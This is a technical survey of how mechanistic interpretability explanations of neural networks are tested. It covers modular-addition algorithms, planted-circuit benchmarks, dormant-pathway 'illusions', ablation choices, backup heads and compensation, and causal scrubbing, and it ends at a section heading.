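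The pizza algorithm's scores equal the clock algorithm's scores multiplied by |cos(15°(a − b))|, where a and b are the two inputs. For 9 + 5 the factor is 0.5, so the right answer leads by half as much as it does with the clock algorithm. For 10 + 4, which also makes 2, the points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores 0 and the pizza algorithm can't produce an answer.

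Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart in networks that add modulo 59. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answer's score among sums with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all sums. It was 0.17 in a typical pizza network and 0.85 in a typical clock network. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two inputs' points affect the scores in the same way, which happens if the network only averages the points but not if it multiplies them. It was 99.37% for the pizza network and 33.36% for the clock network.

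These tests are useful because both networks are accurate and both arrange the numbers in circles, so the clock would have seemed a natural explanation of either. With only one circle kept in the pizza network, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in scores, while the pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining variation to noise.

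The label "pizza" is fairly broad. Zhong and colleagues prove that a similar factor appears whenever a score depends on the two points only through a symmetric linear combination, and they define the pizza by this pattern rather than by a specific circuit. Their networks also used a more complicated calculation than the one above. A low distance irrelevance is therefore better evidence for a family of mechanisms than for any particular one. Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and they left the algorithms of the others for future work.

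### Several circles in one network

The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that lets it multiply inputs. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. The change between the two was fairly sharp. So two teams that report different algorithms may both be right about their own networks, but this result doesn't show that any single network contains several mechanisms.

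The pizza network itself provides better evidence for multiplicity. It places the numbers on several circles, in a different order on each, and runs the pizza algorithm on each circle. The algorithm does poorly on numbers that are nearly opposite on its circle, but those numbers can be close together on another circle, where it does better. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle, and with three it got 91.4% by one measurement and 99.7% by another.

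These circles are not a clear case of degeneracy, because they use the same algorithm and no single circle can do the whole task. Two circles may be redundant copies on the sums they both get right, but they are parts of one larger mechanism on the rest. The network also has three "accompanying" circles that use a somewhat different calculation and work best where the main circles fail, but on their own they get only 16.7% of sums right.

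A network with some clock circles and some pizza circles would be a stronger candidate for degeneracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such hybrids exist, since some networks score between the two types on their measures. But a single algorithm of neither type could also produce an intermediate score. To establish degeneracy, an experimenter would have to keep only the clock circles, then only the pizza circles, and find that the network adds correctly both times, using a different algorithm each time.

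### Transformers with planted circuits

Even careful analysis left about half of the S₅ networks unexplained. Building a known mechanism into a network avoids this problem. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that converts readable code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test their methods on a model they fully understand. However, the compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own dedicated space, unlike in many trained networks.

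In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic models by training transformers to follow a known circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. They started from an existing method, *interchange intervention training*, which assigns network components to each variable of an algorithm. During training, it makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, and penalises the network if their outputs differ.

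That method was too lenient. Networks trained with it reached an IIA of 100%, yet changing components outside the planted circuit still changed their answers. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, one component computes 3x + 2, and two others add x and −x to the output. Swapping the first component always has the predicted effect, so IIA is 100%. The other two normally cancel out, but swapping only one of them changes the output. IIA doesn't detect this because it is measured by swapping only the components in the explanation.

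Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change to the right answer when they swapped a component outside the circuit. They trained each model until it scored 100% on both kinds of swap. In the finished models, only the circuit's components mattered under mean ablation, but components outside it also mattered under zero ablation. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The training penalty allows outside components to add a constant to the output, which zero ablation would remove, so even a planted circuit is correct only for certain interventions.

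When researchers know a network's circuit, they can score automated searches by their errors. At each setting of a search, Gupta and colleagues counted how many of the circuit's connections it found and how many false ones it accepted. Across 16 models, the procedure of Conmy and colleagues did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask. Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. The performance of Conmy and colleagues' procedure was not significantly different from that of a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections.

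This ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. The planted models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfect scores, which would disadvantage gradient-based methods. But their weights were distributed much like those of normally trained transformers, and Conmy and colleagues' procedure behaved more like it does on normally trained transformers when applied to the planted models than when applied to Tracr's. Each planted model is also very small and does only one task. Its circuit is known only at the level of whole attention heads or layers, so it can't be used to settle disputes about what happens inside a head or layer.

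The strict penalty matters more for the question of several mechanisms. It removes any outside component that could change the answer when swapped, and so discourages spare mechanisms of the kind an ordinary network might develop. Researchers can therefore use InterpBench to measure how often a search accepts false connections, but not how well a test detects a real second mechanism. That would take models with two planted mechanisms, such as networks trained on an algorithm that computes the same variable in two ways and needs only one of them. A benchmark would need many such networks, some with two copies of the same algorithm and others with two different algorithms.

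## Interventions that make a wrong explanation pass

An intervention can produce the output change that an explanation predicts merely by opening a dormant pathway, a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when an experimenter swaps a single direction in a layer's activations instead of whole neurons.

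### How a swap opens an unused route

A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the value of the activations h along it is the weighted sum v·h. To swap along v, the experimenter gives the base activations the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

In a simple example, a network with input x has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. h₁ copies x, but no later part of the network uses it, so it is *disconnected*. h₂ is 0 on every input, but the output would change if h₂ did, so it is *dormant*. If x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, the activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 0) and (5, 0).

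| What the experimenter swaps | New activations | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0) | None, because nothing reads h₁ |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | None, because h₂ is 0 on both inputs |
| Both units | (5, 0) | None |
| The diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2) | (3, 2) | The output changes, because h₂ is now 2 |

Along the diagonal, the base's value is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2. Adding the difference, 4/√2, times v adds 2 to each unit. The diagonal therefore carries information about x through h₁ and affects the output through h₂, although neither unit does both.

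In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues use, a third unit, h₃, also copies x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. On ordinary inputs h₂ is 0, so the output equals x and comes entirely through h₃. After the diagonal swap, the hidden units are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. The swap produces the source's value for every pair of inputs, so the explanation "the diagonal carries x" reaches an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, as does "h₃ carries x".

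Unlike a backup head, a dormant pathway cannot use information from the prompt to take over when another component fails. In the toy network, setting h₃ to 0 makes the output 0 for every input because nothing takes over. The diagonal produces the right answer only when the experimenter supplies a value from another run.

### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. According to Wang and colleagues, heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about which of the two names came first, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick the right name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which every component adds its output. Each layer also has an *MLP*, a small network that processes each position separately. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the sending and receiving heads, but Wang and colleagues found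 that it contributed little to the task.

This MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are disconnected. The experimenters used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the hidden activations and another in the residual stream. Intervening on each was meant to make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

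Their main measure was the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that the swap removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the experimenters swapped | Lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
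| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the main receiving heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, and the MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. A researcher who saw only the 46.7% might therefore wrongly conclude that the MLP carries about half the signal. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream worked nearly as well without the part that the receiving heads ignore.

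In the most informative control, the experimenters replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. They could still find a direction in the MLP's activations, and the direction's effect was even stronger, so that effect can't be evidence of anything the MLP learned. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common, because they need only a hidden direction that correlates with the signal and another that can influence the receiver. Most MLPs between a sender and a receiver will have the first because they read the residual stream, and the second because they write to it.

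The paper found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP could change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when the disconnected part of that direction was removed, or when the whole MLP activation was swapped instead.

This may also explain why other researchers had found that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resemble an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway, so its success isn't evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

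### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method under criticism. They argue that the directions reflect how the network responds, so a method for discovering its causal structure should find them. If swapping a direction reliably changes the output in a predictable way, researchers can use that direction to predict and control behaviour, whether or not part of it is disconnected.

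They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the output depends on the hidden units only through 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected part of any direction is its component along (0, 2, 1). For h₃, the unit that carries x on ordinary inputs, that component is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the connected part gives an output of 1.8, while swapping h₃ itself gives 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion too.

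The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length, which shrinks the intervention. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the diagonal also passes, because its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) too. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, and the objection still holds there in a different form. The objection is weaker for GPT-2's MLP, whose connected activations span up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

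Another objection is that the toy network has no privileged description. The diagonal contributes x to the output, the opposite diagonal (−1/√2, 1/√2) contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. The network therefore computes x − x + x, and either positive term can be described as copying the input. Makelov and colleagues accept this about their example. They also concede that calling an explanation illusory assumes some notion of the true explanation, and that this notion is hard to define.

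The diagonal and h₃ would each output x if the experimenter removed everything else. But removing either one and leaving the rest intact gives −x + x = 0, so neither can replace the other in the running network. The diagonal is therefore not a second mechanism of the kind in network A, the earlier example where either of two units could produce the behaviour without the other.

Wu and colleagues are also critical of the evidence from language models:

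- The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find anything. In their own earlier work on another model, IIA was around 85%.
- The share of the lead removed can be large when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the lead is gone but the answer is the same.
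- In the factual task, the experimenters fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that merely forces the source's answer would pass, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The last criticism is convincing, and it makes the factual experiment weaker evidence than the one with names. The objection that few answers changed is only partly convincing. GPT-2's average lead of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of that lead still leaves the right name favored by about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had pointed out that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing many answers by itself.

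When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Both teams therefore place the information about name order in the residual stream, and a researcher who required a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP. Researchers who treat a partial effect as evidence of a partial contribution are the most likely to be misled.

It is still disputed whether the MLP is idle on this task or contains two strong signals that cancel. Swapping the whole MLP can't settle this, because it would have little effect either way. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely, since it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between a sender and a receiver. The control with random weights is also evidence that the MLP is idle. Sutter and colleagues later obtained a more extreme result of this kind, with flexible alignment maps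 reaching an IIA of 100% on untrained models.

Much of the dispute disappears once researchers state which claim they are testing. Swapping the direction in the MLP does change the model's preference, but the evidence is against the claim that the model uses this direction on ordinary inputs to track the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which earlier components at the same position can't bypass, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

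### When the ablation decides the verdict

Dormant pathways are a problem for interventions that insert information. When a test removes information instead, its result depends on the value used to replace what was removed, a problem that Geng and colleagues measured.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, documented this for published circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the indirect object task, whose original score was 87% of the full model's lead. Some reasonable variations put the score above 100%, and others put it below 0%:

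- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components rather than connections.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence gave lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies.
- With mean ablation, the score rose as they averaged over more reference sentences.

The circuit's score also depended on how results were averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands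 of per cent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may do so partly because its errors cancel.

Resampling can push a model towards a wrong answer as well as remove information. In one task, a model names which of three sports an athlete plays, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Mean ablation of the whole model gave roughly that accuracy. Resampling the whole model gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but this doesn't refute it, because it was meant only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

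Even in a network with a known mechanism, no single ablation is the correct one, because the choice of ablation changes which connections the circuit needs. Miller and colleagues examined a transformer compiled with Tracr that reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions to an attention head. These are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation erases them, which makes the connection necessary. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampling but scored the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none of their three search methods recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues scored connections against the circuit appropriate to resampling, versions of all three methods recovered it perfectly.

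Two teams could therefore report different circuits for this network even though it has only one mechanism and neither test is weak. This would happen if one team treated working out the positions as part of the task and the other took them as given.

### Averages and paired prompts

The replacement value can also hide part of a mechanism even from a researcher who is trying to find it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, encountered this problem in small language models for Python code. They trained the models with most weights fixed at zero so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was non-zero. For each of 20 tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could choose well between two possible continuations, and they replaced the value of each part outside the circuit with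 that part's average over the training data.

In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the code first creates an empty set or an empty string. When the variable appears again later, the model must continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

Gao and colleagues describe how a model solves a version of this task in which the variable is always called "current":

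1. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string.
2. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place.
3. The second head copies the type from there to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its choice.

Patching between paired prompts misses components whose activations don't differ within a pair, as in the earlier example of the Colosseum and the Louvre. Here both prompts contain the same variable name, so a search would leave out the components that carry it. The remaining circuit would pass on the type but couldn't explain how the model finds the right variable. Replacing activations with their average over the training data, which contains many different names, removes the name and shows that the model needs it.

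Early in the project, Gao and colleagues found that patching between paired prompts made it much easier to get good scores, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying". They give no figures for this comparison, but the example is sound because it follows from how the pairs are built.

Mean ablation is still a lenient test. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fall short of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test with two requirements. Activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and the circuit must still work when supposedly irrelevant components are set to any value they take on the training data, not just their average. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

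They defend the average by arguing that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a component chosen at random, but their search chooses which components to ablate by how well the remaining circuit performs. If a few ablations happen to help, the search will favour them, much as distributed alignment search can select a dormant pathway. They also adjusted the scale and offset of each pruned circuit's final scores, which could hide some of the damage.

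Two further results support their circuits. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. The explanations also predicted new mistakes. In one model, an attention head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake with nothing ablated, and an explanation that was only an artefact of ablation would probably not have predicted it.

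### Four ways a test can be weak

A false explanation can pass for several reasons, and each calls for a different check:

| Weakness | Why the error goes unnoticed | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few interventions | The cases that would contradict the explanation never come up | More trials, including inputs whose features vary separately |
| Unnatural activations | The intervention opens a route that ordinary inputs don't use | Swapping the whole component, removing the disconnected part, or repeating the search with random weights |
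| Information left in place | The replacement value preserves something the mechanism needs but the explanation omits | Replacement values from a wider range of inputs |
| Too coarse a unit | The swap also moves the part that really does the work | Swapping smaller parts separately |

Correcting one weakness in an intervention can make another worse. In network B, swapping units together hid which one mattered, and swapping them one at a time exposed the false explanation. But in GPT-2, dividing the MLP into arbitrary directions made a dormant pathway possible, and swapping the whole MLP showed that something was wrong. Similarly, a wider range of replacement values removes more information but can push the network further from its normal operation.

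Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured a similar conflict in BERT, an older language model. The model had to choose verbs in sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers altered the model's internal representation of whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separately trained classifiers to check how fully it had changed and whether the same information about the other noun had stayed intact. Methods that changed the subject's representation more fully tended to preserve the other noun's less well, and none was reliable in every layer. Methods that replaced "singular" with "plural" were far more reliable than those that tried to erase the information.

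## Removing one mechanism to see whether another takes over

Suppose two explanations of a behaviour have passed every test so far, one attributing it to a set of components P and the other to a set Q. Researchers can remove P alone, Q alone, and both together.

| What the network contains | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms, each sufficient | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Behaviour lost |
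| Only the mechanism in P | Behaviour lost | Behaviour remains | Behaviour lost |
| One mechanism that needs both sets | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost |
| Contributions that add up | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker by the sum of the two |

The earlier two-unit networks, A and B, fit the first two rows. In a language model, P and Q often depend on the same earlier components. The experimenter has to leave those in place, because removing them would disable both mechanisms and make it look as if there were no alternative.

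It also helps to measure how far the right answer's score falls, not only whether the answer changes. If d(P) is the fall when set P is removed, then d(P and Q) − d(P) − d(Q) is positive when each set compensates for the loss of the other and zero when their effects add, as they mostly did for the neurons in Yavuz's experiments.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example of a takeover is in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, where three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found these heads with *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along routes to the model's output that pass through no other attention head. This measures the head's direct effect, because later heads don't receive the change. But when the researchers ablated the three heads completely and let later heads respond, other heads,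 which they called *backup name movers*, started copying the name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, the model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one on average. Removing the three name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

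To check whether the backups' response preserved the lead, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen, so other parts of the model probably adjusted as well. About two thirds of the original lead remained, so the backups' response is only part of the reason the model can do without its name movers.

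The response depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effect of removing them. They then ranked all other heads by how much their importance grew after each removal. After the name movers were removed, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. After a matched set was removed, it did so 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

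### Active and dormant mechanisms

Removing both mechanisms together doesn't show whether both were working beforehand. For example, a network might have an input x that is never negative and three hidden units. Unit s copies x. Unit b computes x − s, so it is 0 as long as s works. Unit n is always 0. The output is s + b + n.

On every ordinary run, s supplies the whole output. If an experimenter sets s to 0, b becomes x and the output stays the same. Removing b alone also leaves the output unchanged, and removing both s and b makes it 0. Network A gives the same results, but both of its units carry x on ordinary runs, whereas b carries nothing until s is removed.

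The explanation "b supplies x" is therefore true of the damaged network but not of the intact one. By the earlier definition, the network contains two mechanisms, since b can produce the behaviour. But two explanations of how the intact network produces its output can both be true only if both mechanisms operate in it. A dormant backup only supports a claim about what the network would do if a part failed.

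Researchers can separate the cases by recording what each component contributes to the output on unmodified runs, then comparing that with its contribution after the removal:

| Q's contribution on unmodified runs | Q's contribution after removing P | Likely role of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | About the same | Already working alongside P |
| Near zero | Clearly positive | Dormant backup |
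| Negative | Closer to zero | Suppresses the answer, and now does so less |

Both measurements are necessary. In the example, b and n have the same activation on every ordinary run, the output is equally sensitive to each, and ablating either alone has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on such measurements of single components in the intact model can reliably distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

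By this standard, GPT-2's backup heads are not fully dormant, since they contribute 0.57 to the lead even when no heads are removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also observed the backups moving names in more general text. When they gave the backups the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups started to copy the name on the original task too. The backups and name movers seem to do the same job in response to the same signal, which the name movers usually act on first. That makes them closer to redundant copies of one step than to two different algorithms. An explanation that includes only the name movers is incomplete, but it correctly describes most of what happens on an ordinary run.

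A component that works entirely through later components has no direct contribution. A low direct contribution is therefore good evidence of dormancy only for components that would write the answer themselves, as these heads do.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each of 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they ablated one layer at a time, resampling from 15 other prompts to reduce noise.

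They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring word. Its *total effect* is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers use.

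In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

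The 70% includes two different responses. Some attention layers contribute more, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred word lower it less once the layer that raised it is gone. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, so the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the first component removes both changes, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Nothing else in the network can do the first component's work, even though 70% of it appears to have been replaced.

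McGrath and colleagues found that this second response grew with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs, so the 92% figure is not evidence of a second mechanism for recalling the fact.

### Compensation without a replacement

Normalisation can also make an ablated component look less important than it is. Before a language model computes its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right word's score:

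$$\Delta\text{score}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Here Δdirect is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even if no later component has reacted.

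Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on general text. In many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because compensation varied so much between words that it was hard to summarise as a percentage. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

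Normalisation alone doesn't explain why GPT-2's backup heads become more important. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance and stood out more clearly from the other heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair usually occurs because other components were already opposing the removed one, and that opposition weakens. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons' activations in steps from the value on a true statement to the value on its false counterpart, or the reverse, rather than simply deleting the neurons, and measured how later components responded.

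A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat until some threshold and then rise. Most components instead changed linearly. Of the 81 components that the chosen neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those supported the verdict more as the neurons supported it less. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the results at steps in between fairly well.

In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% figure, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in the value from an opposite statement may not.

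Ahmad and colleagues extend their conclusion to indirect object identification, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line and moved against the signal. This downward slope doesn't show that a head opposed the right answer in the intact model. The backup heads' rise from 0.57 to 1.68 also gives a downward slope, even though as a group they supported the right name from the start. A straight line is good evidence against a hidden switch, but it doesn't distinguish a component that stops suppressing the answer from one that starts contributing more. The main study also covers only one task, with a one-word answer.

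*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that separates these two responses in Pythia-410M. The experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another. The backup response grew with each removal, while other heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost stopped.

The experimenters then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked their direct output to selected later heads only. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads must therefore respond to something other than the loss of direct input, so compensation is not a single phenomenon.

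### Searching again after deleting a circuit

In the experiments so far, researchers started with known components and observed how others changed. They can also delete a whole circuit and repeat the search that found it. If the network contains a second mechanism elsewhere, the new search should find it.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 small and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their task depends on *animacy*, the distinction between living agents and things. A model should favour words for people, such as "engineer", after "The bridge was inspected by the", and words for things, such as "storm", after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers compared the average scores of about 400 to 450 nouns of each kind.

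Their search ranks connections by each one's estimated effect on this comparison. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the "flooded" prompt but gave the circuit's connections their signals from the "inspected" prompt. *Faithfulness* is the share of the difference between the two prompts that this restores. They deleted the connections in the smallest circuit they had tried that reached 85% faithfulness, then ran the search again. They also repeated the experiment after deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

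| Model | Faithfulness of the original circuit | Best circuit found after deleting the original | Whole model without the top 20 connections | Best circuit found after deleting the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.2% | 0.04% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.1% | 0.02% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.9% | 0.007% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6% | 0.003% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The search found almost nothing in any of the models. Deleting an arbitrary set of 20 connections would not have had this effect, since the most damaging of the other sets that Punzo and colleagues tried still left at least 58% faithfulness. They conclude that the original circuit isn't one of many equivalent sets of connections, but add that a backup might still appear with a different measure of success, different prompts or a much larger and less compact set of connections.

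The last two columns are nearly equal, which limits what the second search adds. Without the 20 connections, the whole remaining model could barely do the task, so unsurprisingly no part of it could. The ablation had already ruled out a spare mechanism that works without those connections.

Neither experiment rules out two mechanisms that share an early step. One of the most important connections in these models runs from the input to the first layer's MLP, and it seems to pass on verb information that later steps need. Deleting it could disable every mechanism that depends on the verb. Similarly, GPT-2's backup heads would probably not take over if the experimenter also deleted the earlier heads that signal which name is repeated. The backup heads could take over because Wang and colleagues removed only the last step and left that signal intact.

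A more informative version would keep the early connections, delete only the later ones that use information from the verb to favor one noun over another, and then search again. If faithfulness stayed near zero, that would be evidence against a second route from the verb to the answer. If faithfulness recovered, the researchers would still have to measure the new components' contributions in runs of the unmodified network to learn whether they were already contributing before the deletion.

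## Stricter tests and how to combine them

Removal experiments are hard to interpret if one of the candidate mechanisms doesn't exist, so it makes sense to test the candidates more strictly first. Swapping one component checks one claim of an explanation. But an explanation also includes claims that some components don't matter and that others respond to only part of the input. A mistake may show only when the experimenter tests several of these claims together.

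### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test an explanation by swapping activations inside the network. If the explanation treats two inputs as equivalent for some component, swapping that component's activation on one input for its activation on the other should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run, and measures how well the network still performs. The circuits of Gao and colleagues did not meet this method's full requirements.

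Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second exceeds 3. Components p, q and r feed a fourth, s, which gives the answer. According to the explanation, p carries whether the first number exceeds 3, q carries whether the second does, and s carries whether either does. The third number and r don't matter. One round of the test goes like this:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
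2. The explanation says that s carries only the answer, so pick another input at random for which the answer is "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. To compute s, the experimenter needs activations for p and q that fit (8, 0, 4). Its first number exceeds 3, so for p pick any input where that is true, such as (4, 1, 2). Its second number does not, so for q pick an input like (9, 2, 6).
4. Since r doesn't matter, give it its activation on any input at all.
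5. The explanation also says that p ignores the second and third numbers, so take those from yet another input. Component p might then run on (4, 7, 3). Do the same for q, which might run on (6, 2, 8).
6. Let s compute its output from these activations, and compare it with the right answer for the reference input.

None of the reference input's numbers reach the output. If the explanation is correct, the answer should still be "yes".

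### What causal scrubbing catches and what it misses

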